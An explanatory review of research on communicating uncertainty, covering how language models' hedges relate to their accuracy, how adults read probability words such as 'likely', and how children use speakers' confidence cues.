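# Communicating Uncertainty to People Who Cannot Interpret Hedges

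## What has to happen for a hedge to change what a listener believes?

A hedge, such as "I think", "maybe" or "probably", marks a claim as less than certain. A booster, such as "definitely" or "I know", marks it as certain. A speaker who says "I think the shop closes at six" rather than "the shop definitely closes at six" expects the listener to take a little care. Linguists have studied both closely in academic prose, where Ken Hyland defines hedging as a way to "withhold complete commitment to a proposition". Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer in ordinary sentences and are sometimes wrong, so a hedge on a doubtful answer might help people decide what to check.

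A confidence signal is anything that shows how sure a speaker or system is. Words are one kind, and others include a shrug and the 70% beside the rain cloud in a weather app. *U-Lens* (2026), a paper on long chatbot answers, groups the signals that researchers have tried with AI into numbers, graphics and words.

Speaker calibration is the match between how sure a speaker sounds and how often the speaker is right. A friend who is right nine times in ten when she says "definitely", and about half the time when she says "I think", is well calibrated. Reliance means acting on an answer without checking it, such as driving to a shop because the friend said it was open. Calibrated trust is reliance that is high where the source is usually right and low where it is usually wrong. A listener with calibrated trust drives to the shop if the friend says it's "definitely" open, but looks up the opening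 hours if she says "I think it's open".

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, distinguishes trust from reliance, though the two words are near synonyms in everyday speech. Trust is an attitude, which researchers mostly measure with questionnaires, and reliance is behaviour, which they can observe. People may distrust a system and still have to use it. Overreliance is accepting a system's wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting its right ones.

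### From the speaker's doubt to the listener's decision

A hedge helps a listener only if four conditions are met. The speaker must be more doubtful about claims that are more likely to be wrong, and the wording must reflect how doubtful the speaker is. The listener must then understand the wording as the speaker meant it, and act on that understanding. If any one of these conditions fails, the hedge is useless.

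Suppose a quiz player feels equally unsure about every answer and gets 60% of them right. He can honestly say he is "60% sure" of each one. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use a constant 60% like this to distinguish calibration, where stated confidence matches the rate of right answers, from discrimination, where confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. The quiz player is perfectly calibrated, but because his confidence never varies, listeners can't use it to tell which answers to doubt.

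A language model's confidence partly separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A common measure of this is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, models mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. The wrong answer therefore has the higher confidence in roughly 15 to 30 of every 100 such pairs, and changing the wording of a hedge cannot correct this.

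Even when a speaker doubts the right things, listeners can't learn this from the wording unless it reflects that doubt. An employee may tell a manager "you might have the wrong file" while knowing that it is the wrong file. According to research surveyed in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), people hedge out of politeness, and they hedge more towards someone of higher status. A missing hedge does as much harm as an insincere one. In a March 2025 test that the paper describes, ChatGPT answered wrongly 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses.

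When language models do hedge, the same phrase can reflect different levels of confidence in different tasks. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They estimated a model's confidence in a sentence by asking it the same question several more times and counting how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged that confidence over all the sentences containing a given phrase, such as "I think". Within a task, different phrases had similar averages, and these averages shifted between tasks. The ranking of phrases by confidence looked steadier, but much of that steadiness came from including sentences with no hedge. Without those sentences, the rank correlation between tasks for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from 0.88 to 0.27 (1 would mean the same order in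 every task). A reader might therefore learn something from whether such a model hedges, but very little from its choice of hedge.

Then the listener has to understand the words as the speaker meant them. Adults differ widely in the chances they attach to words like "possible". A doctor who calls a side effect "possible" may mean one patient in fifty, while the patient hears one in two. Models and readers can differ too. Language models put probability words in much the same order as people do but attach higher chances to them, according to *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026).

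People reading in a second language may miss a hedge altogether. In *Learners' Awareness of Hedges and Boosters in Academic Discourse*, Đorđević, Vesić Pavlović and Pavlović (2026) gave 91 Serbian agriculture students 15 English sentences modelled on research articles and asked them whether each sentence's author was completely certain, fairly sure or uncertain. On a scale from 0 to 1, the students scored 0.73 on sentences with boosters, 0.53 on sentences that marked a claim as probable, and 0.31 on sentences that marked it as merely possible. Guessing would give about 0.33. Results varied a good deal across the five sentences with the weakest hedges. About half of the students or more read two of them correctly, but none of the 42 master's students read another one correctly.

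Finally, a person can see that a source is poor and follow it anyway. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with an AI assistant. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer every time. They rated this assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet they followed it on 61% of the final trials. The final question was the one each student had felt least sure about, so many may have had no better basis for an answer. In a later experiment, the final question was one that participants had answered confidently and correctly, and an equally bad record cut the assistant's success rate to 21%. Participants in these experiments had a track record to warn them rather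 than a hedge, but a listener who understands a hedge must also decide whether to follow the source.

Listeners sometimes follow a speaker's wording closely. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". Heeding hedges helps listeners only if the speaker hedges more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

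### Lower trust and calibrated trust

Studies of hedging often report that people relied less on hedged answers, and it is tempting to count that as success. Lower reliance can come about in two ways. The listener may trust everything less, right answers included, or may withdraw trust mainly from the wrong answers. Only the second brings trust closer to calibration. A simple measure tells them apart:

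*reliance on right answers − reliance on wrong answers*

Both terms are percentages, so the result is 100 points for a listener who accepts every right answer and no wrong ones, and zero for a listener who accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

In an invented example, an AI system gives 100 answers. It states 80 of them plainly, and 72 of those are right. It hedges the other 20, and 8 of those are right. A listener who believes every answer ends up with 80 right answers. A listener who checks only the hedged answers, and always finds the truth, corrects 12 errors and ends up with 92. The remaining 8 errors go unchecked because the system stated them plainly.

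Now suppose that the system attaches the same hedge to all 100 answers, right or wrong (a blanket hedge). The answers are as good as before, but the hedge no longer shows which ones to check. Someone with time for 20 checks has to pick them at random and will end up with 84 correct answers on average.

| Invented listener | Answers checked | Right answers at the end | Reliance on right answers | Reliance on wrong answers | Difference |
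|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believes everything | 0 | 80 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Checks only the 20 hedged answers | 20 | 92 | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Sees a blanket hedge, checks 20 at random | 20 | 84 on average | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Sees a blanket hedge, checks everything | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The blanket hedge makes the random checker more cautious than the believer, and a study that recorded only average reliance would show a drop from 100% to 80%. But the random checker still relies equally on both kinds of answer. Checking everything gives the best result but takes five times as much checking, so the system saves the listener no work.

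An experiment with real answers shows why it is worth subtracting the rate at which people agree with wrong answers from the rate at which they agree with right ones. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports on 192 adults who each saw eight hard medical questions with AI answers, four right and four wrong. Participants who saw no confidence signal agreed with an estimated 82.7% of the right answers and 51.7% of the wrong ones, a difference of 31 points. Another group, who saw each word shaded according to the model's uncertainty, agreed with 88.6% and 57.3%. The difference was still 31 points because the shading had made people more willing to accept right and wrong answers alike. With one uncertainty score for the whole answer, the figures were 76.6% and 55.1%, a difference of 21.5 points. That looks worse than no signal, but the differences between the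 groups on this measure were not statistically significant. None of the signals reliably improved the accuracy of people's final answers.

Agreement is a rough measure of reliance because participants in this experiment could look things up before answering, and a person who already knows the answer will agree with good advice without relying on it. Raees and Papangelis make the second point about the field in general. Their preferred remedy is to record people's answers before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in their review did. Researchers can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to right advice, and how often they keep a right answer despite wrong advice.

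The difference between the two acceptance rates can change even when a listener's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones does not. Altay and Pfänder warn that a similar score, common in misinformation research, mixes the ability to tell true from false with a general readiness to accept or reject. Under the standard statistical model of such judgements, a listener who leans neither way might accept 69% of right answers and 31% of wrong ones, a difference of 38 points. If the same listener becomes more credulous but keeps the same ability, the rates could be 93% and 69%, a difference of only 24 points. Studies should therefore report both rates alongside the difference.

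The wording of a model's explanations can help readers judge how much to trust its answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), researchers chose explanations whose wording matched the model's own confidence. Compared with the model's usual explanations, these brought readers' confidence closer to the model's actual accuracy and helped readers better distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

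### Who the listeners are

Every listener is worse off when the speaker's doubt is misplaced or the wording doesn't reflect it. Listeners differ in how they interpret a hedge and how they act on it.

Young children have trouble understanding the hedge itself. Matsui and Miura (2009) cite an experiment by Moore, Bryant and Furrow in which four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, had begun to tell reliably how certain a speaker was from verbs such as "think" and "know". Adolescents know these words, so their difficulty is more likely to be in acting on what they understand, though there is little direct evidence about them. The undergraduates who kept following a bad assistant were 21.6 years old on average, so applying that result to fifteen-year-olds is a guess.

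Adults with low numeracy, meaning those who struggle with numbers and percentages, are prone to misreading confidence stated as a figure, according to research cited by Ulmer and colleagues. Replacing "probably" with "70%" looks more exact, but these listeners may misunderstand the number too.

Readers of a second language tend to overlook hedges or misunderstand their purpose, and neither lessons nor expertise seems to prevent this reliably. The master's students in the Serbian study had taken classes on hedges and boosters, and they averaged 7.7 correct readings out of 15, against 7.6 for bachelor's students who had not, though the master's students' English was slightly weaker. *Los matizadores* describes experiments with 30 Spanish researchers, who often failed to identify the hedges in an English passage or regarded hedging as evasive.

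Non-experts may understand every word of a hedge and still be unable to tell whether it expresses real doubt or is just polite, because they don't know enough to judge the claim itself. This also makes it hard for them to act on a hedge, since checking an answer takes some idea of where to look and what would count as a mistake. Experience with an assistant does not necessarily help. When Jones and colleagues withheld the correct answers, an assistant that had been wrong every time persuaded 48% of participants to accept a wrong answer on the last question, while one that had been right every time persuaded 38%. That difference could easily be chance. Most of the evidence on reliance on AI comes from people in this position, with novices used in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

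## How do adults turn words like "likely" into chances?

In March 1951, American intelligence officials told policymakers that a Soviet bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later, the chairman of the State Department's planning staff asked one of the officials, Sherman Kent, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the chairman, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him the same question. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

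The disagreement among his colleagues troubled Kent more than the misunderstanding with the reader. They had worked on the text together and thought they agreed. The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten later called this an "illusion of communication". People assume that everyone reads a probability word as they do, so they don't think to ask what others mean by it.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that matched words to odds. Their first version gave numbers to eleven phrases, but their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions. The second version had five steps, including "almost certain" for 93%, give or take about 6 points, "probable" for 75%, give or take 12, and "probably not" for 30%, give or take 10. Some colleagues liked the table and others laughed at it, and Kent gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. A companion survey by Wark, in *The Definition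 of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and its near synonyms but much disagreement on other expressions.

### The numbers people give

Verbal probabilities are words that stand for a chance, such as "likely" or "unlikely". Most researchers study them by asking people to give a number for a phrase. In an early study, *Empirical Scaling of Common Numerical Probabilities Verbal Phrases* (1967), 188 people rated 41 phrases. They put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%. If the two phrases were exact opposites, "quite unlikely" would be at 21%. Other researchers ask people to choose a word for a given chance, or to rate how well each of several numbers fits a phrase. For one person, 75% might fit "likely" perfectly, 60% fairly well and 40% not at all.

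In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* (2026), the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski describes an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave numbers for 19 phrases. In *How Likely Is “Likely”?* (2026), Thimons calculated the figures in the table from the quiz data. The last column leaves out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of answers.

| Phrase | Middle answer (median) | Range of the middle 80% of answers |
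|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 20% | 5% to 30% |
| Might happen | 40% | 15% to 60% |
| About even | 50% | 50% to 50% |
| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25% to 80% |
| Likely | 75% | 60% to 85% |
| Highly likely | 90% | 75% to 95% |
| Almost certain | 95% | 90% to 99% |

People agree most on "about even" and the phrases near certainty. They disagree most on phrases built on "might", "could" and "possibility", which are also common hedges. British intelligence analysts officially use "realistic possibility" for a chance of 40% to 50%, but the typical quiz-taker read it as 60%. Small differences in the table mean little, since more than half of all answers were multiples of ten. The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, and most were well-educated people from Britain or the United States, so a broader group might well disagree more.

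"Possible" is especially ambiguous. Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used or understood it to mean chances from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* summarises research in which some readers put it near 0% and others near 50%, so the average describes few of them. Kent had noticed that the word has two uses. It can mean only that something is not ruled out, or that the odds are low, as in the series "certain, probable, possible".

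Averages across many studies look more orderly. *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) combined 21 articles covering 35 expressions. The averages rose in fairly even steps, from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", and the review treats the 35 expressions as a shared vocabulary. But for 29 of them, the results differed between studies by more than chance would explain. A writer can't use the averages to predict how a particular reader will take "likely", which people in one of the studies placed anywhere from 50% to 95%.

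Individuals use these words more consistently than groups do. Vogel and colleagues cite evidence that each person gives a phrase a fairly stable number, and that people rank phrases in much the same order even when their numbers differ. Two people who talk every day could therefore learn what the other means by each phrase, but someone who writes for thousands of strangers can't learn this about each reader.

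### Readers and the climate panel's official key

If people disagree about what a word means, an organisation can try to define it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, publishes definitions of its probability terms. "Very likely" means a chance above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%.

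Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested whether readers understood the terms this way. They had 223 students and other members of the University of Illinois community read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants gave their best, lowest and highest estimates of the probability the authors intended. One group saw the sentences alone, another saw the official key and could reopen it at any time, and two more saw a numerical range printed beside each term.

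Across the first two groups, the median estimate was 86% for "very likely", 67% for "likely", and 33% for both "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%.

The key helped only a little. For the four main terms, the full range a reader gave fell inside the official one 6% of the time without the key and 13.5% with it. This is a strict test, because a reader who put "very likely" between 88% and 98% would fail. But the key also barely reduced mistakes in ordering the terms, which averaged 1.8 per person without it and 1.7 with it. Printing the range beside each term brought readers closer to the official meaning.

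Budescu and his colleagues later repeated the test in 24 countries. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. The average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

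The problem lies partly in the key, whose ranges don't match ordinary usage. When researchers redrew the ranges to fit how Americans use the words, about 40% of British and Australian readings fell within them, compared with 26% for the official ranges.

People also ignore keys. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) report in *Verbal probabilities* that readers in the multinational study who had a link to the key opened it about one time in eight. In their own similar experiment, 924 people, mostly Australians, read sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range for a term overlapped with the official one. A reader who answered 1% to 15% for a term that officially meant 5% to 20% would score 53%. The average score without a key was 32%. Numbers in brackets beside the word improved scores substantially, but a link to the key and a pop-up under the mouse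 pointer did not.

The finding that readers drift towards 50% needs some care, because "very unlikely" sits near the bottom of the scale and most misreadings can only push the average up. A few wild answers can't explain a median of 33%, though. The sentences may have added to the difficulty, since some contained double negatives, such as "unlikely" followed by "not". But Budescu and colleagues found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term. Participants in Kucharski's quiz, who saw the phrase "highly unlikely" with no sentence around it, gave a median of 5%. The two groups also consisted of different kinds of people, so the comparison can't show how much the sentence matters.

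Readers who take strong and weak terms to mean about the same chance lose information that would help them decide which claims to check. Suppose a source's "very likely" claims are right 95% of the time and its "likely" claims 70% of the time. A reader who takes both to mean about 70% will check too many of the "very likely" claims or too few of the "likely" ones.

### Why the same word changes its meaning

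Listeners combine a probability word with what they already know about the event. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people gave the same expressions higher numbers for common events than for rare ones. A "good chance" of rain in Glasgow may suggest 80%, and a "good chance" of an earthquake there far less. This is sensible if the speaker has left the listener to account for how common the event is, but if the speaker has already done so, the listener counts it twice. Training doesn't remove the effect. Wintle and colleagues cite research on weather forecasters, who learn fixed numbers for their terms but still vary as much as other people when the context changes. Language models' prior beliefs about a statement similarly distort the numbers they attach to its probability words.

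The severity of an outcome also changes the chance people infer. In an experiment by Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert, which Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher chance when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. People raise their estimate to allow for tact, since a doctor who thinks a patient will probably go deaf may say "possibly" to soften the news.

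Patients have some reason to correct for tact, since people do hedge more when the consequences are serious, according to other research that Ulmer and colleagues cite. A patient who does this will be right if the doctor is being tactful but will overestimate the risk if the doctor is simply unsure, and the patient can't tell which from the word alone. People may attribute the same motives to a language model, whose hedges reflect its training and the conversation so far.

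Two phrases can also stand for about the same chance but draw the listener's attention to opposite outcomes. The Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen, who studied this with Wibecke Brun, called it directionality. Teigen (2025) recalls introducing the idea in a 1987 talk. "A chance" draws attention to the event happening, while "a doubt" draws attention to it not happening. Researchers can detect the direction by asking people to finish a sentence. People usually complete "There is a chance of a flood, because..." with a reason for a flood, such as heavy rain, and "A flood is unlikely, because..." with a reason against one.

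*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, 481 British residents read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. The first group put the chance at 24% on average and the second at 19%. Yet 97% of the first group chose a reason why the outcome would not happen, compared with 20% of the second. Participants were also more likely to think that a scientist was disagreeing with other scientists if the scientist said "unlikely" (48%) rather than "a small possibility" (22%).

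Direction can also affect what people do. The paper cites a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". The effect on concern is less clear. In one experiment with 802 people, the wording did not affect people's concern about a climate projection, but in another with 873, the positive wording raised concern about a projected temperature rise.

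When people put a probability into words, whether they choose a word that suggests the event will happen or one that suggests it won't depends on what someone else has just said. Juanchich and colleagues describe a study in which people tended to call a 30% probability "unlikely" after another speaker had estimated 50%, but "a chance" after an estimate of 10%. A hedge can therefore be a reply to an earlier estimate, and someone who didn't hear that estimate may take "unlikely" as a plain report of the odds.

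### 30% of what?

People can misread a number too, even when they get its size right. In 2005 Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues published a survey of people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York about the forecast "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow". The survey offered three readings: that it would rain for 30% of the time, over 30% of the area, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, but a majority chose it only in New York. In the four European cities, people judged it the least suitable of the three and favoured "30% of the time".

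Someone who takes a "30% chance of rain" to mean that it will rain for 30% of the day believes that rain is certain. They understand the number but not what it means in the forecast, because the forecast left out the days that the percentage refers to. A chatbot that says it is "70% confident" in a long answer is similarly unclear, because the figure could be the chance that the whole answer is right or the share of its statements that are right.

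Numbers can also look more exact than they are. Ulmer and colleagues point out that speakers often round, and that listeners usually understand a figure such as 65% as approximate, while 52% suggests a measurement.

### Numeracy and second languages

Doctors often describe chances in words because they fear patients with low numeracy won't understand numbers. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which only about 35% of obstetricians and gynaecologists routinely used numbers to discuss screening tests.

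Patients who are told about a risk in words still have to judge how big it is, and they often judge it badly. Andreadis and colleagues reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand health risks or prefer to be told about them. The average chance people assigned to "rare" ranged from 7% to 21% across studies. On European medicine labels, "rare" means between 0.01% and 0.1%, so even the lowest average was 70 times the official maximum. A patient who reads that a serious side effect is "rare" may refuse a useful drug because of a very small risk.

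This is a reason to doubt that words help people with low numeracy, but it doesn't show how those people read them. Many of the studies said little about who took part, and only 4 of the 33 reported social or economic status. Low numeracy makes percentages harder to understand, but it is much less clear whether it also changes how people read "likely" or "rare". Other personal characteristics seem to matter little. Budescu and colleagues found no link with age or sex in their 2009 experiment. In Kucharski's quiz, Americans gave estimates only about 1.03 times as high as British participants, though there was some trend with education.

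Readers may also misinterpret these words when English is their second language. Vogel and colleagues describe a study of 23 expressions in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked the phrases in a similar order but gave them considerably different numbers. Someone from another country might therefore know that "probable" is stronger than "possible" but misjudge how strong it is. Readers with weaker English may not even know the order, as the Serbian students' trouble with weak hedges suggests. Kucharski's data provide little evidence about such readers, since only 40 of his 5,174 participants described themselves as not fluent in English. The multinational IPCC study doesn't provide that evidence either, because it used translated surveys to compare languages.

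### Do words help the listener or the speaker?

Budescu gives two reasons why people keep using words despite this confusion. Words feel more natural, and an exact number can make the speaker's knowledge seem more precise than it is. Listeners, however, tend to prefer numbers. Vogel and colleagues cite a study in which physicians preferred to give probabilities in words, while their patients preferred to receive numbers. In 10 of the 12 groups whose preferences Andreadis and colleagues could compare, most people wanted numbers, either alone or alongside words. Doctors who avoid numbers for their patients' sake are therefore often going against what patients say they want, although patients may prefer a format that they don't understand.

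The preference also depends on the setting. Ulmer and colleagues cite research in which speakers in medicine and intelligence analysis tended to favour numbers, especially when the consequences were serious. That seems inconsistent with the survey of obstetricians and gynaecologists, though what people say they prefer may differ from what they do at work.

The better argument for words is that speakers often have no exact number to give. The IPCC's authors disagree with one another, and a loose term can cover the spread of their views. This helps readers only if the looseness they perceive matches the authors' real uncertainty, and it seems not to. Budescu and colleagues find it hard to believe that any author who wrote "very likely" about past temperatures had a probability below 70% in mind, yet a quarter of readers took the term to mean less than 70%. Much of the vagueness comes from differences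 between readers, not from uncertainty about the climate. A speaker without an exact figure can give a range instead, such as 66% to 85%.

Words like "likely" also convey reasons and advice. "There's a chance the treatment will help" encourages a patient to try it, while "it's doubtful that the treatment will help" discourages the patient, even if the odds are the same. This is useful to someone who can't easily weigh the odds, as long as the speaker knows what is at stake and has the listener's interests at heart. A friend who says that a wild mushroom is "unlikely" to be poisonous may mean a 20% chance. The word suggests eating it, but a 20% chance of poisoning is an excellent reason not to. The friend could give the advice openly by saying, "There's a one in five chance that it's poisonous, so don't eat it."

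Some benefits of hedging go mainly to the speaker. Ulmer and colleagues note that it protects a speaker's reputation when a claim turns out to be wrong. That is fair if the doubt was real, but a vague word also makes it hard to tell afterwards whether the speaker was wrong. If a forecaster says an event "may well" happen, no outcome can show that the forecast was mistaken. Wintle and colleagues argue that terms with agreed numbers let people check forecasts against events. Listeners need such checks to learn how far to trust the source. Kent complained that phrases like "may well" let his colleagues hint at odds they had no evidence for.

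Kent called these colleagues "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". He conceded with regret that there were probably as many poets among his readers as among his writers. Such readers take in the general meaning of a sentence, so they miss the precision of a term carefully chosen to mean 75%.

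## When do children begin to use a speaker's hedges?

Adults disagree about what probability "likely" expresses, but nearly all of them know that "I think so" is weaker than "I know so". Young children still have to learn this. They depend on other people for most of what they know and can rarely check what they hear, so telling a sure speaker from an unsure one would give them some protection against other people's mistakes.

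### How researchers find out whom a child believes

Selective trust means believing some informants (people or machines that make claims to a listener) more than others. Psychologists usually study it in children by having two informants disagree.

*Do children interpret informants’ confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) used this method with 51 four- and five-year-olds. Each child first watched videos of two women naming familiar objects, such as a dress and a desk. Researchers call this the history phase because it gives each informant a record. One woman said "Oh I know", raised a finger and looked satisfied. The other said "I guess", shrugged and looked puzzled. The child couldn't see the pictures the women were holding, so couldn't tell whether either woman was right.

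In the test, the experimenter showed the child a picture of an unfamiliar object, and the women gave it different names. One was sure it was a "heem", and the other guessed it was a "bloof". The experimenter then asked the child what the object was called. Both names were invented, so the child could rely only on the speakers. Across five objects, the children chose the sure speaker's name 73% of the time, compared with about half the time if they had ignored confidence.

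Researchers can change the history phase to study other cues. To study accuracy, they let the child see the familiar objects while one informant names them correctly and the other names them incorrectly.

### From shrugs to "I know"

Children seem to respond to a speaker's manner before they respond to the words. *How Do Children (and Adults) Interpret Confidence Cues?* (Juteau, 2025) describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds preferred to copy the way a confident person used a new object. In a 2010 study by Birch, Akmal and Frampton, two- and three-year-olds preferred to learn from someone who stood upright with her chin high rather than someone who shrugged and tilted her head.

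Children begin to use what speakers say about their own certainty at three or four. By that age, they consider whether a speaker claims to know which toy is "the blicket" when deciding whether to accept the name, according to research by Sabbagh and Baldwin cited in *Developmental shifts in children's and adults' use of informant accuracy and calibration* (Gelpí, Bridgers and colleagues, 2026). Jaswal and Malone found that three-year-olds ignored an odd name for an object when the speaker said "I think" and looked unsure.

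In an experiment with puppets, Moore, Bryant and Furrow found that children distinguish "know" from "think" from about age four. Two puppets named different boxes as the place to find a piece of candy, one saying that it knew and the other that it thought so. The puppets took turns being the more certain one over twelve rounds, and nobody told the child which choices were right. Four- and five-year-olds mostly chose the box named by the puppet that said "know".

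The puppets differed in their words, but in most of these experiments the unsure speaker also shrugs, frowns and raises her voice at the end of the sentence. Researchers combine these cues so that children will notice at least one, but this makes the results hard to apply to written hedges, which have no gestures or tone of voice. Juteau cites a study in which three- to five-year-olds recognised uncertainty better when they could see the speaker's gestures, so a written "I think" is probably a weaker signal than the combined cues in most experiments.

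The evidence for two-year-olds is also less secure than it looks. In the second of three experiments, Juteau and colleagues gave the naming task to 67 children aged about three (31 to 39 months). The children favoured the sure speaker on the first object but not over all five. The researchers worried that the task relied too heavily on language for this age, so they added one that needed none. A man on video played with some unfamiliar toys, either confidently or hesitantly, and the child then had two minutes with the same toys and some others. Children preferred the toys he had used, but his confidence made no reliable difference to how long they played with them or how many of his actions they copied.

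Even among older preschoolers, the preference for a confident speaker is modest. The table adds results from *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* (Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch, 2014) and *Individual Differences in Children’s Preference to Learn From a Confident Informant* (Juteau, Cossette and colleagues, 2019). In every row, a child who ignored confidence would score about 50%.

| Experiment | Children | Choices that matched the sure speaker |
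|---|---|---|
| Juteau and colleagues, 2024, first experiment | 51, aged 4 and 5 | 73% |
| Juteau and colleagues, 2024, second experiment | 67, aged 2 and 3 | 55% (could be chance) |
| Brosseau-Liard and colleagues, 2014, confidence only | 48, aged 4 and 5 | 59% |
| Juteau and colleagues, 2019, first study | 48, aged 4 and 5 | 59% on the first visit, 63% on the second |
| Juteau and colleagues, 2019, second study | 50, aged 3 to 5 | 65% and 58% on two versions of the task |

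The 2019 studies tested whether the same children favour the sure speaker each time. In the first, children did an identical task twice, usually about a week apart, and their two scores had a correlation of 0.41, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. In the second, they did two similar tasks in one session, and the correlation was only 0.24. A child who follows the sure speaker once may well not do so the next time. The claim that children use confidence "at four" therefore describes a group average, and a parent or designer can't assume that a particular four-year-old will notice a hedge.

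### When the hesitant speaker has been right

A speaker's confidence is their own estimate of what they know, and according to *Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue*, that estimate is prone to considerable error. Past accuracy is a better guide to what a speaker knows. Brosseau-Liard and colleagues ran an experiment with 96 four- and five-year-olds in which confidence and past accuracy conflicted.

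Half of the children first saw a history phase, in which two women made claims about four familiar animals. One woman was always right but hesitant, and guessed with a shrug that whales live in the water. The other was always wrong but confident, and said that whales live in the ground. The women then made conflicting claims about four unfamiliar animals, such as the lanternfish, each as hesitant or confident as before. The other half of the children saw only the claims about unfamiliar animals, so they could judge the women only by how confident they seemed.

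Children who did not know the women's records sided with the confident woman 59% of the time. Those who had seen the records sided with her 40.5% of the time. The younger half of this group, up to about five years and one month, sided with her 49% of the time, about what guessing would give. The older half did so 32% of the time.

Brosseau-Liard and colleagues offer two explanations for the younger children's results. Younger children may not realise that a good record is worth more than a confident manner, or they may realise it but still find a confident manner hard to resist in the moment. Forgetfulness doesn't explain the results. Most of the children could say afterwards which woman had been right, the younger ones almost as often as the older ones, and the link with age remained when the researchers left out those who couldn't.

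The older children chose sensibly, but they did so by ignoring the hedge rather than using it. The hesitant woman had been right all four times, so her "I guess" carried no information. The children could judge her accuracy only because they already knew where whales live. A child who asks about something unfamiliar can't track a source's accuracy unless somebody later tells the child which answers were wrong.

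Fobert (2024), in *An Investigation of the Epistemic and Social Credibility Cues*, found a similar priority over a wider range of ages. When accuracy and confidence conflicted, 87 children aged three to eight relied on accuracy to decide which informant was knowledgeable. Judging who is knowledgeable may be easier than deciding whose new claim to accept.

### Sure about this, or a person who knows things?

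When a speaker says "Oh, I know!", preschoolers mostly take it to mean only that the speaker is sure about this one thing. A listener could also take it as a sign that the speaker is knowledgeable and should be believed next time too.

The first experiment by Juteau and colleagues tested this by having the two women switch roles for about half of the children. The woman who had been sure in the history phase became hesitant in the test, and the hesitant one became sure. If children had formed a lasting view of each woman, the switch should have confused them. But children chose the currently sure speaker's name 71% of the time after a switch and 75% without one, a difference that could easily be chance. Even on the first object after the switch, 81% chose the name from the currently sure speaker.

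The new signals may have outweighed the old ones, so a third experiment, with 41 four- and five-year-olds, removed confidence from the test. The researchers told the children that the two women had written down their answers, and the experimenter read the words aloud in a neutral voice. The children chose the previously confident woman's word 50% of the time. They also showed no reliable tendency to think that she knew more about bugs or planets, although 25 of 37 said they would prefer to play with her. The 28 children who correctly remembered who had been confident chose her word 56% of the time, still too close to half to count as a preference. A small carry-over from her earlier confidence is possible, but the experiment was too small to detect one.

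Judging each answer only by the confidence expressed in it is useful when the speaker hedges well, because a hedge on one answer should lower trust in that answer and not in the next. But a child who forgets how confident a speaker sounded each time can't learn that this speaker sounds sure about everything.

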